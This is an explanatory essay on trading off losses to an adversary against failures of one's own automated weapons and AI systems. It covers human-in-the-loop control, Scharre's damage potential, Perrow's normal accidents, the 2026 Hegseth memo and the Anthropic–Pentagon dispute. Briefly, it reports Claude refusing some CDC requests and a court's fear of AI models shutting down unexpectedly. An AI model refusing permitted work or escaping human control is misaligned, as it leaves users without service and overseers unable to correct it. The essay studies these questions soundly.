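# Weighing losses to an adversary against failures of one's own automated systems

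## The two kinds of loss and what determines their size

The crew of a warship under missile attack can have the ship's defence system track the missile and recommend a shot for one of them to approve, or they can set the system to fire automatically. An undated US Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes both settings for the computer that connects a ship's radars to its weapons and decoys. If the crew approves each shot, a missile may arrive before they have decided, but on automatic the system may fire on something that is not a missile.

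Trading firms, companies patching servers against hackers, states that fear a nuclear first strike and developers who hand work to an AI system all have to weigh losses to an adversary against failures of their own systems. An adversary-imposed loss is harm that an opponent inflicts, including harm people suffer because they acted too slowly. A self-inflicted loss is harm done by one's own system when it malfunctions, is tricked, or pursues a goal its owner did not want. The damage from a missile that a gun failed to fire at is an adversary-imposed loss, but if the gun fires on a friendly aircraft, the loss is self-inflicted, even if an enemy caused the mistake by feeding it false signals.

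The US frigate Stark suffered an adversary-imposed loss on 17 May 1987, when an Iraqi fighter hit it with two Exocet anti-ship missiles in the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21, according to the Navy historians Hunt and Arevalo (2022). In the timeline in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the fighter's radar locked on to the ship at 21:02. A minute later a radar operator asked to send the standard radio warning, and the officer in charge answered "No, wait." The fighter turned towards the ship at 21:05 and fired at 21:07, from 22.5 nautical miles away. The first missile struck at 21:09. The ship carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that can find and shoot incoming missiles by itself, but the crew had it on standby. The captain said he could not switch it to automatic in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's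 Failure to Detect Missile*.

A different setting might not have saved the 37 people who died. The missiles came in near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, perhaps in its blind zone. The gun's calibration was overdue, and although its radar searches for targets even on standby, there is no sign that it detected the missiles. The loss that automation avoids is the difference between the harm without it and the harm with it, which for the Stark may have been 37 lives or none.

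The crew also had reasons to hold back. Iraq was close to being an ally, its air force had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months, and its aircraft passed over US warships every day. The regional command was anxious to avoid political incidents, and shooting down a friendly Iraqi aircraft would have been a serious one. If the gun had been left on automatic, each of those flights would have been an exposure, meaning an occasion on which the system could fail.

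### Who can still stop the machine

How much harm a failure does depends partly on what a person can still do about it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes three arrangements. A person is in the loop if the machine performs a step and then waits for approval before the next. A person is on the loop if the machine carries on by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop if they can neither approve the machine's steps nor stop it in time.

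The US system that protects bases from rockets and mortars keeps a person in the loop. It tracks the incoming round and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, then an operator confirms the target and presses a button to authorise the shot. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with similar defences that have a mode putting the person on the loop instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile batteries among weapons that have been able to fire without a person triggering each shot for decades. An earlier version of US Department of Defense policy allowed such automatic fire to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks that came too fast or in too great a number, but never with people as the targets.

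These labels describe a person's role but are a poor guide to how well the person performs it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. According to Breaking Defense (2017), the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire unless someone overrode them. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-autonomous mode, and an operator accepted the computer's mistaken identification of the aircraft as a missile and approved the shot. In both accounts, a person could have stopped the shot but did not.

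According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon counts a person as out of the loop when a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. Scharre's definition differs slightly because it depends on whether anyone can act in time rather than on the weapon's design, and time matters more for estimating how large a loss could be. The official wording may change, since a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

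### Damage potential

Scharre's name for the harm a failing system can do before someone stops it is damage potential. It depends on two things. One is the hazard of the task in its setting: a failing toaster spoils breakfast, a failing car can kill, and the car is more dangerous in a crowded street than on a closed track. The other is the time between the failure and the correction. For weapons Scharre adds the speed of firing, the amount of ammunition and the distance the weapon can travel. He gives no formula, but the idea comes to roughly this:

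damage potential ≈ harm per wrong action × wrong actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it

Ammunition sets a ceiling, since a gun with nothing left to fire does no more harm.

Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor to find enemy radars, and supposes that the sensor starts mistaking friendly radars for hostile ones. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target, and the crew can stop launching more. The Harpy, a small drone that destroys itself on its target, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a friendly radar, but it can hit only one target. A larger drone that carries several missiles and needs an operator's approval to fire each one would also search for hours, but if one missile hit a wrong target,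 the operator could withhold the rest. Without that requirement, the same drone might fly for 8 to 24 hours and fire at one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles. The sensor fails in the same way in all four cases, so the differences in harm come from how much damage each weapon can do before a person can intervene.

### Why speed cuts both ways

People automate a defence because the attack is too fast for them to handle. The Stark's attacker fired from 22.5 nautical miles and the missile arrived about two minutes later, so it covered a nautical mile in five or six seconds. Phalanx engages missiles within roughly the last mile, so anyone who had to approve its fire would have about five seconds to assess the target and respond.

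If that is too short for a person to approve a shot, it is also too short to veto one, because both decisions require seeing and understanding the same things. An officer supervising an automatic Phalanx would then be officially on the loop but in practice out of it, at least for the first burst. *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, by the CNN reporter Lendon, gives the gun's top rate as 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. If the officer needs ten seconds to realise that something is wrong, the gun could have fired 750 rounds by then, ammunition permitting. A slower gun would do less harm in that time, but it would also be worse at stopping missiles.

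Scharre compares the situation to riding in a self-driving car. A steering wheel is useful to an attentive passenger in a slow car, but at motorway speed in dense traffic it gives a distracted passenger only an "illusion of control."

The delay can be long even when the machine is slow, because people have to work out what has gone wrong before they can fix it. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators took eight minutes to discover that someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed. They took two hours and 20 minutes to find that a pressure valve had stuck open, though they had plenty of controls and some 2,000 alarms. Scharre concludes that a human supervisor often cannot prevent the first failure but can keep it from repeating. He argues that the Patriot crews of 2003, who shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, did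 this by regaining control each time before the error could spread.

### The basic sum

Damage potential gives the size of one failure. To compare automating with not automating, one also needs to know how often failures will happen, and the usual way to put these together is an expected loss, the average over many repetitions:

expected self-inflicted loss = exposures × chance of failure per exposure × damage potential

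People tend to underrate the number of exposures. Patriot batteries fired 11 times in the 2003 invasion, and two of those firings, or 18 percent, brought down friendly aircraft. But there were 60 batteries in the field and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so a Pentagon advisory board put the number of times a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft in the millions. If it was only one million, the system failed once in 500,000 exposures. Scharre also calculates that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a friend per exposure, which may look safe in a test report, would hit about a hundred over a million exposures.

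On the other side of the comparison is the loss that automation prevents:

adversary-imposed loss avoided = attacks × fall in the chance that an attack succeeds × harm from a successful attack

In an invented example, a ship expects four missile attacks on a patrol. If the crew approves each shot, one attack in ten gets through; on automatic, one in forty does. A hit kills 40 people. The expected deaths are 4 × 1/10 × 40 = 16 with approval and 4 × 1/40 × 40 = 4 on automatic, so automation saves 12 lives. Suppose also that 10,000 friendly military aircraft pass within range during the patrol, that the automatic system wrongly fires on one in 100,000, and that each wrongful firing kills two people before the crew shuts the system off. The expected self-inflicted loss is 10,000 × 1/100,000 × 2 = 0.2 deaths, so automating is clearly better.

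This result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. If the ship is beneath an airline route and each of those aircraft carries 150 people, the expected self-inflicted loss rises to 15 deaths, more than the 12 lives that automation saves. If the aircraft are still military but the failure chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is 20 deaths. The crew could reduce the number of exposures by using automatic mode only during an attack. If a hundred airliners pass in those hours, the expected loss beneath the airline route falls from 15 deaths to 0.15. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre explained that navies use the mode in roughly this way. People activate it when missiles may be coming, and the system then operates on its own. But someone has to recognise the attack in time to switch the mode on, and the Stark's crew did not.

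The example also favors the crew by assuming they never shoot at a friend. Real crews sometimes do, whether or not a computer advises it. A fair comparison would count only the additional self-inflicted losses that automation causes, and that number could be negative if the machine is better than people at telling friend from foe.

### Why the sum is hard to do

The risk of many systems failing together is easy to overlook. If a navy puts the same software on 50 ships, the expected loss is 50 times that of one ship whether the ships fail separately or all on the same afternoon, but the consequences for the navy would be very different. Scharre asks militaries to consider what every copy of a weapon could do at once, since a flaw in one is probably in all of them. People also make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

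The chance of failure is also hard to estimate, because the figure usually comes from tests, which may not resemble real use. US Department of Defense policy requires a weapon to have performed adequately "under realistic conditions," but an enemy has every reason to create conditions that the testers did not think of. Even without an enemy, experts can disagree enormously. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100, mostly from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Applying that range to the military aircraft example gives an expected self-inflicted loss of anywhere from 200 deaths to 0.2, even if every other number in the calculation is exactly right.

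Finally, some losses are impossible to recover from. Expected loss is an average, and it is a sensible guide for someone who will face the choice many times and can absorb the bad outcomes. The Patriot shootdowns were terrible for the families, but as Scharre notes, they did not change the course of the war. A failure that starts a war or destroys the fleet leaves no later choices over which losses could average out, which is one reason some people prefer other decision rules.

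Some people think that moving too slowly is the greater danger, a view also found in a Pentagon memo of January 2026. They expect losses to the adversary to outweigh losses from their own systems' failures. Others worry more about their own automation, and expect failures to be more likely and more damaging than anyone estimated beforehand. A third group doubts that anyone can estimate these losses reliably in advance, and would automate only where a fixed limit on ammunition, area or running time keeps the damage tolerable even if the estimates are badly wrong.

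## The view that moving too slowly is the greater danger

In a memo on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War), told Pentagon leaders and commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's goals match its owner's. Read narrowly, the sentence concerns only systems that pursue the wrong goal, but the surrounding orders also affect how carefully anyone checks for ordinary malfunctions or for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

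### What Hegseth ordered

Most of the orders are about how fast the department buys and installs AI. Its Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how quickly seven leading projects deploy their systems and how long each round of changes takes, and report the results monthly. One of the seven builds AI agents to help run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The office must also arrange with suppliers to have the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and Hegseth makes this a primary criterion for future purchases.

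A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not set by an act of Congress. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes contracting, hiring and security approvals, but also "test and evaluation and certification." He wants officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. In a speech at SpaceX three days later, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks," Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Treating them this way also changes who gets the blame if a skipped test would have caught a fault.

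Some of this would reduce safety very little. Hegseth asks, for example, that once one office has checked that a program is secure, a second office accept the result instead of repeating the work. Waiving rules is a bigger step. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic testing, is department policy and not a statute, so on its face the board could waive parts of it.

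"Outweigh" compares two quantities, but Hegseth estimates neither the losses that slowness would cause nor the failures that haste would cause. He also does not distinguish between a ship's gun and a program that drafts target lists. The sentence is perhaps best read as an instruction to favor speed when neither quantity is known.

The published text contains no instruction for commanders to take people out of the loop. Fielding a weapon quickly and letting it fire without approval are separate decisions, and people who hold this view argue for them differently. They cite massed attacks and jamming as reasons to let machines act alone, and the value of an early lead and of learning by use as reasons to field them sooner.

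### Attacks that outrun people

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, often gives the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes him as saying that a human operator may not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at. He argues that an automatic response in space would carry little risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you." According to Pirate Wires, he applies the same reasoning to Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield with some weapons in orbit, where AI might have to tell a missile from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire.

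Ninety seconds is much longer than the five or so that Phalanx allows. If software has already sorted the missile from the decoys, a person on the ground could probably approve a single shot. The argument is much stronger when there are many targets. If an operator needs 15 seconds for each one, they can approve six shots in 90 seconds, but a swarm of 30 drones would take seven and a half minutes. Five operators could share the work, or one could approve the whole wave at once without any real check on each target.

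So the case for automatic fire depends on an attack too fast or too large for either remedy and a machine that can tell threats from friends, preferably in a place with few friends. A ship facing incoming missiles in open sea can meet these conditions, and so might an interceptor in space. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in orderly airspace, but rejects them for close combat on the ground, where fighters hide among civilians. In 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion, he authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have helped, but he would not have let it make the decision.

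This argument mostly doesn't apply to offensive targeting, because an attacker can usually choose when to strike. There are exceptions, such as a mobile launcher that drives off after firing, but much of the hurry in AI-assisted targeting comes from the AI itself. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, since the software shortens the time in which anyone can intervene. Commanders have a deadline when an enemy missile is on its way, but a faster list of targets creates one only if they insist on keeping up with it.

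The AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about this difference in scope. According to Michael, as reported by SecurityWeek, the company offered exceptions to its limits on military use, first for the hypersonic missile and then for a drone swarm. Michael refused to continue case by case because he could not predict what the military would need AI for over the next 20 years, and he demanded "all lawful use." Anthropic replied that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The two sides were closest on missile defence, where the reaction-time argument is strongest, but that argument does not by itself justify the demand for all lawful uses.

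Written policy did not cause all of the slowness either. In 2021 an Army colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that the rules required a human to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive had no such requirement. Better training in the existing rules might have saved some time.

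### Jammed radio links

Jamming a drone's radio link cuts off its operator, whatever policy requires. A drone that depends on its pilot may then crash or fly home, but one that can find and attack targets by itself can keep fighting. Both sides in Ukraine are rapidly deploying drones and interceptors with autonomous AI, according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*. About two years ago, ten drones that chose their own targets killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes a Ukrainian drone maker as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area.

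The jamming argument holds only if there is no good way to protect the link, and sometimes there is one. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits their range. The drone must also be trustworthy on its own, because jamming that stops a person from approving an attack also stops them from calling one off. Under the jamming argument, loss of contact is a reason to give the weapon more freedom, but the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed degraded communications among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

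The argument from jamming applies to drones and uncrewed boats far from their operators, many of which are used to attack. It doesn't apply to close-in defence of a crewed ship, where the crew can control the gun without a radio link. Even with drones and uncrewed boats, a person can often choose the target before launch, as with the HARM missile, and the weapon can then complete the attack without a link. Jamming is a good reason to build weapons that can do this, but building one that searches an area and picks its own target needs a further reason, for instance that nobody can locate the targets beforehand.

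### An early lead

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries." A team of Harvard students explained the reasoning in a debate with assigned sides. According to the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, they argued that falling behind in technology is the most dangerous risk, that being first is the best deterrent, and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. Their opponents answered that speed and innovation do not produce security by themselves.

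How much a side loses by being cautious depends on the size of its lead. A two-month delay for testing would not erase a one-year lead. It would erase a one-month lead, but a month is decisive only if something happens in it. The argument for speed is stronger when delays compound. If testing stretches each six-month cycle of improvement to eight months, a rival that skips testing completes four cycles in two years, while the side that tests completes three. This is presumably why Hegseth wants staff to measure cycle time.

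A lead must also be hard to copy. The June memorandum has agencies help companies resist "malicious distillation attacks," in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one, so the White House evidently thinks rivals can copy part of the lead. The lead must win wars too, which technical leads often have not done. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, recall that General Westmoreland expected electronic sensors to transform the battlefield in Vietnam, and that the Viet Cong got around them with fairly simple countermeasures. Agincourt, which Hegseth chose as the name of the project building his new drone command, is another example. English longbows beat a larger French army there in 1415, but France won the war, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare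 Command*.

This argument applies more widely than the other three, since anything from office software to missiles might add to a lead. For the same reason, it helps little in deciding whether a particular weapon should fire by itself. A navy could win the race to build the best missile defence and still require its crews to approve each shot.

### Learning by use

Hegseth's memo mentions putting AI in operators' hands and "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt." *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he drew the same lesson from Ukraine in a September speech, saying that no single type of drone wins wars and that what counts is a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt." The need to adapt is probably the best answer to people who simply ask for more testing. A test range cannot reproduce an enemy who keeps changing tactics, so an army that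 waits for complete results may get a weapon designed for tactics the enemy no longer uses.

A military learns from using a system only if operators notice its failures and survive them, someone records and fixes them, and the lessons carry over to the next version. Cheap drones launched by the thousand come closest to meeting these conditions. Missile defence systems, such as the Patriots in 2003, meet them poorly because they so rarely fire in combat. Crews could still learn a good deal by disabling the weapon and letting the system track passing aircraft and record what it would have shot at, which avoids the risk of live use and requires no haste.

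Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models also weakens his case here. If a unit uses an AI system 100 times a day and the model fails badly once in 10,000 uses, the unit will use it 3,000 times in a month and have about one chance in four of seeing the failure before the next model arrives. The new model may fail in a different way, and the unit would then have to start learning again. Many units could learn much faster by pooling their records, but somebody would have to collect them.

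### The critics, and the cost of delay

Abou-Elias and Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, complain that the memo equates success with adopting technology quickly, whether or not it is reliable. That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact" to guide funding. But he asks for no count of failures, so a project could score well while its accidents went unrecorded. Abou-Elias and Hartung also object that he gives no detailed guidance on the laws of armed conflict or on time for Congress to oversee the work. The Lowy Institute's article raises a broader worry, that states racing to be first will neglect safety.

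Supporters reply that delay harms people too. Michael told Fortune (2026) that when he realised the military depended on one AI supplier, he wondered what would happen if the software went down in the next fight, or some refusal happened, "and we left our people at risk". This is an odd example of the harm done by delay, because he fears a failure of software that the military has already fielded. It supports having a second supplier and testing both.

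The general point is sound, though, and in principle one can put a number on it:

lives lost to delay = attacks per month × months of delay × lives saved per attack

Suppose an enemy attacks a base once a month, and each attack kills ten people without a new defence and two with it. Testing the defence for three months before using it would mean 24 more deaths. The test would still be worth doing if it had a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would have killed 300 people, since it would save 30 lives on average. If there were no attacks, the delay would cause no deaths. So the instruction to weigh risks as if at war matters a great deal, because officials who follow it must assume that delay will cause many deaths. That was an assumption in January, but seven weeks later the United States was at war with Iran.

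### US policy since June

The presidential memorandum of 5 June still emphasises speed, but it requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions, and a robust one keeps up its performance in other conditions too. People can shape a steerable system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, and they can monitor and correct a controllable one. Steerability is very close to what Hegseth called alignment, the absence of which he had ranked as the lesser risk five months earlier.

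In the invented example of a ship on patrol, whether automation was worthwhile depended on the chance of failure. The standard contains no numbers, and a commander could not determine from its definitions what chance is low enough. The memorandum assigned work that may provide an answer. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods of testing, called for an AI test range if Congress funds one, and gave Hegseth until early September to update the directive on autonomous weapons.

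Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, see less of a break. Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, finds more continuity than change but asks whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out the responsible parts.

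Congress has been moving towards firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require people to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which is needed for learning by use. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also write the existing weapons review into law, so a board that can waive only non-statutory rules could not waive it. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

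On 30 September, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star commander. Under an internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, the command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027, and the president is to receive a nominee to lead it by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs an act of Congress, but the memo's two signatories write that without one the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

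## The view that one's own automation is the greater danger

Hegseth told commanders to accept imperfect systems because delay helps the enemy. Opponents of this view answer that an enemy usually has to succeed one attack at a time, while a fault in software that a whole force relies on can cause failures everywhere at once. They also doubt that more care would remove the risk, an idea that goes back to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the Three Mile Island accident and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984.

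### Why some accidents are "normal"

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarises his theory, which starts from the fact that nothing people build is perfect. A system can fail because of its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or surroundings, so engineers add backups, buffers and alarms to handle the failures they expect. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, getting past the safeguards and baffling the operators. If the operators also have no time to think, the failures spread from part to part and may bring down the whole system.

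Two conditions have to hold. One is complex interaction, in which parts with no obvious connection can affect each other, as in a chemical plant that heats one process with the waste heat of another. An assembly line is simpler, because a fault halfway along won't combine unexpectedly with one near the end. The other condition is tight coupling, in which each step triggers the next and nobody can delay it, reorder it or substitute something else. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, since people understand why it breaks even if they can't stop the flood. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can replace an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. Nuclear plants have both properties, and so, in Perrow's view, do aircraft and military early-warning systems. He calls their accidents normal, even if they are very rare, because the possibility of them is part of the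 system.

Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. As Scharre tells it, a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps came on, but a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and a repair tag on another system hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve also stuck, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators then cut back the emergency water, as they had been trained to do, which made matters worse.

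Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that adding safeguards also adds complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Better management is also hard to achieve in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling calls for central control because there is no time to consult, but complexity calls for leaving decisions to the people on the spot, because only they can make sense of small, odd failures. Perrow saw no clear way to have both without massive redesign. An automatic weapon favours central control, since its programmers decide how it will respond long before the battle.

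Perrow weighed how many people a technology could kill in one accident against the cost of using an alternative, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He would have kept shipping and genetic engineering under tighter limits, and thought chemical plants and airlines needed only modest improvement. In a passage Scharre quotes, he says the options for the worst systems are to "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them."

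Applied to weapons, the rule gives different answers in different situations. For a ship under missile attack in open sea, the alternative to an automatic gun may be a hit like the one on the Stark, so the rule allows the gun. For a drone that hunts radars on its own, the alternative is to require approval before each shot, which sacrifices little unless the enemy jams the link. The rule can be used without knowing how often the system will fail. That helps when nobody knows, but the rule therefore treats a disaster expected once in ten years much like one expected once in ten thousand.

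Perrow's own cases also show that inevitability explains less than one might expect. He concedes that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not normal accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. Catastrophes are also rare. After the Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people in India, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest town happened to be favourable. Luck of this kind is probably less protective against weapons, because a weapon that has misidentified friendly forces as enemies will steer towards them, while a gas cloud kills only people downwind.

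### Accidents with an enemy present

Scharre adds to the theory that in war, unlike in a nuclear plant, someone is trying to make the system fail. An enemy may hack it, spoof it, or learn how it behaves and exploit that. Even if the enemy does none of this, a weapon still reacts to the enemy's machines, and because neither side shows the other its software, nobody can test beforehand how the two sides' systems will interact.

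War also lacks a safeguard that stock markets have. Exchanges halt trading in a share when its price falls too quickly, and they did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. No outside authority can halt a battle, so each military has to build its own means of stopping its weapons.

Scharre worries most about mass fratricide, the large-scale killing of one's own side. Because identical autonomous weapons probably share the same flaws, a whole fleet could attack friendly forces at once. He grants that such weapons may work properly nearly all the time and may even fail less often than weapons under human control, but he argues that a rare failure could be large enough to outweigh that reliability.

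A partly similar failure occurred when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computer systems failed, and the military nearly lost the jets. Everyone knew about the date line, but no test had revealed how it would affect the software. The failure shut down the computers but did not cause an attack. Mass fratricide would require a fault that makes a weapon choose the wrong targets but otherwise leaves it working, and Scharre has no large-scale example of that. He extrapolates from the two Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, asking what would have happened if no crew had been there to intervene.

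A self-inflicted loss could also be the larger one for other reasons. A force that has just shot down its own aircraft, or has switched off its air defences in alarm, is easier to attack, so the first loss may lead to another inflicted by an adversary. Scharre also points out that sending an armed, fully autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis could amount to letting it decide whether to start hostilities. The losses from an unintended war might not be limited, as the Stark's terrible loss was. Even a drone that never fires can be a serious problem if it stops responding to commands, because friendly forces have to keep clear of it as they would of a moving minefield.

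### Machine learning

Perrow was writing about machines whose engineers had specified how each part should behave. Older automatic weapons are like this. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can in principle trace a mistake to its source, though Army investigators never established why one Patriot missile hit a US Navy fighter. Engineers train a machine-learning system on examples instead of writing its rules, and nobody can tell in advance what it will do with an input unlike those examples.

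ARI's main concern is that such a system fails without warning. If a model has learned to recognise targets from overhead pictures of Houston, its accuracy may fall sharply over Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs. Its answers will look as confident as before, so the operator sees nothing wrong and approves. Newer models have learned from far more varied data, so such gaps should be rarer. But they may also be harder to find, and operators who have seen the system succeed many times will be less inclined to check.

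ARI thinks the cases for and against autonomy rest on the same facts, such as the loss of a radio link. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. The exceptions are sensible, but five seconds looks too short, since an officer supervising Phalanx has about that long, which is hardly enough time to step in.

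### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was partly about whether current AI is reliable enough to use force on its own. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an uncontested account of the talks. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that the company allow all lawful uses, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

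The company's chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published the day before the Pentagon's deadline. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough for them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection to surveillance was mostly about civil liberties rather than malfunctions.

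Amodei gave no failure rate and described no test, so his statement is an expert's judgement and cannot settle how often Claude would fail. It still carries some weight, because companies rarely tell a customer with a contract worth up to $200 million that their product is unfit for a use the customer wants to keep open. His position is milder than Perrow's, since he thinks research could make these weapons acceptable, while Perrow thought no amount of effort would be enough for some systems.

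Hegseth argued mostly about who would control the department's use of AI, not about its reliability. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. In a post three days later, which Peacock (2026) copied in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, he insisted on "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose." The security association ASIS noted that Congress has passed no law on the use of AI in national security, and that the Pentagon could change its own policy on autonomous weapons. A promise to stay within the law would therefore have restrained the Pentagon less than Anthropic's terms did.

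The Pentagon then barred Anthropic from military contracts as a supply-chain risk, and two courts ruled in opposite ways under different laws. In August the district court held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant one.

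Both sides feared that the software would fail, but in different ways. The loss is self-inflicted if a weapon fires at the wrong target, but inflicted by the enemy if the weapon refuses to fire at an incoming missile. The court record gives only limited support to the fear of a refusal. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. A model can still refuse because of its training or built-in safeguards, and in 2025 Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Testing could show how often the military version refuses requests and how often it picks the wrong target.

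### Organisations that rarely fail

Some scholars think Perrow was too pessimistic. According to high reliability theory, the main rival to his own theory, organisations can run dangerous systems safely if they train hard, learn from experience and make safety a goal at every level.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is strong evidence that effort can reduce failures of one's own systems. In April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy responded with strict rules for the parts that keep seawater out and those that let a flooding submarine surface. Shipyards have to document the materials and workmanship of these parts, and inspectors check the evidence before certifying the submarine. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did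 not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 21. Better technology surely explains some of the improvement, but it is hard to believe that the Navy's efforts made little difference.

SUBSAFE is a weaker guide to autonomous weapons. It covers a limited set of parts with a clear purpose, and it protects against seawater rather than an adversary who looks for weak points and changes methods when the Navy fixes one. The programme also holds submarines back until the evidence is complete. Anyone who cites it as a reason to trust military AI should want the same requirement for military AI, yet Hegseth's memo lists certification among the "blockers" to remove.

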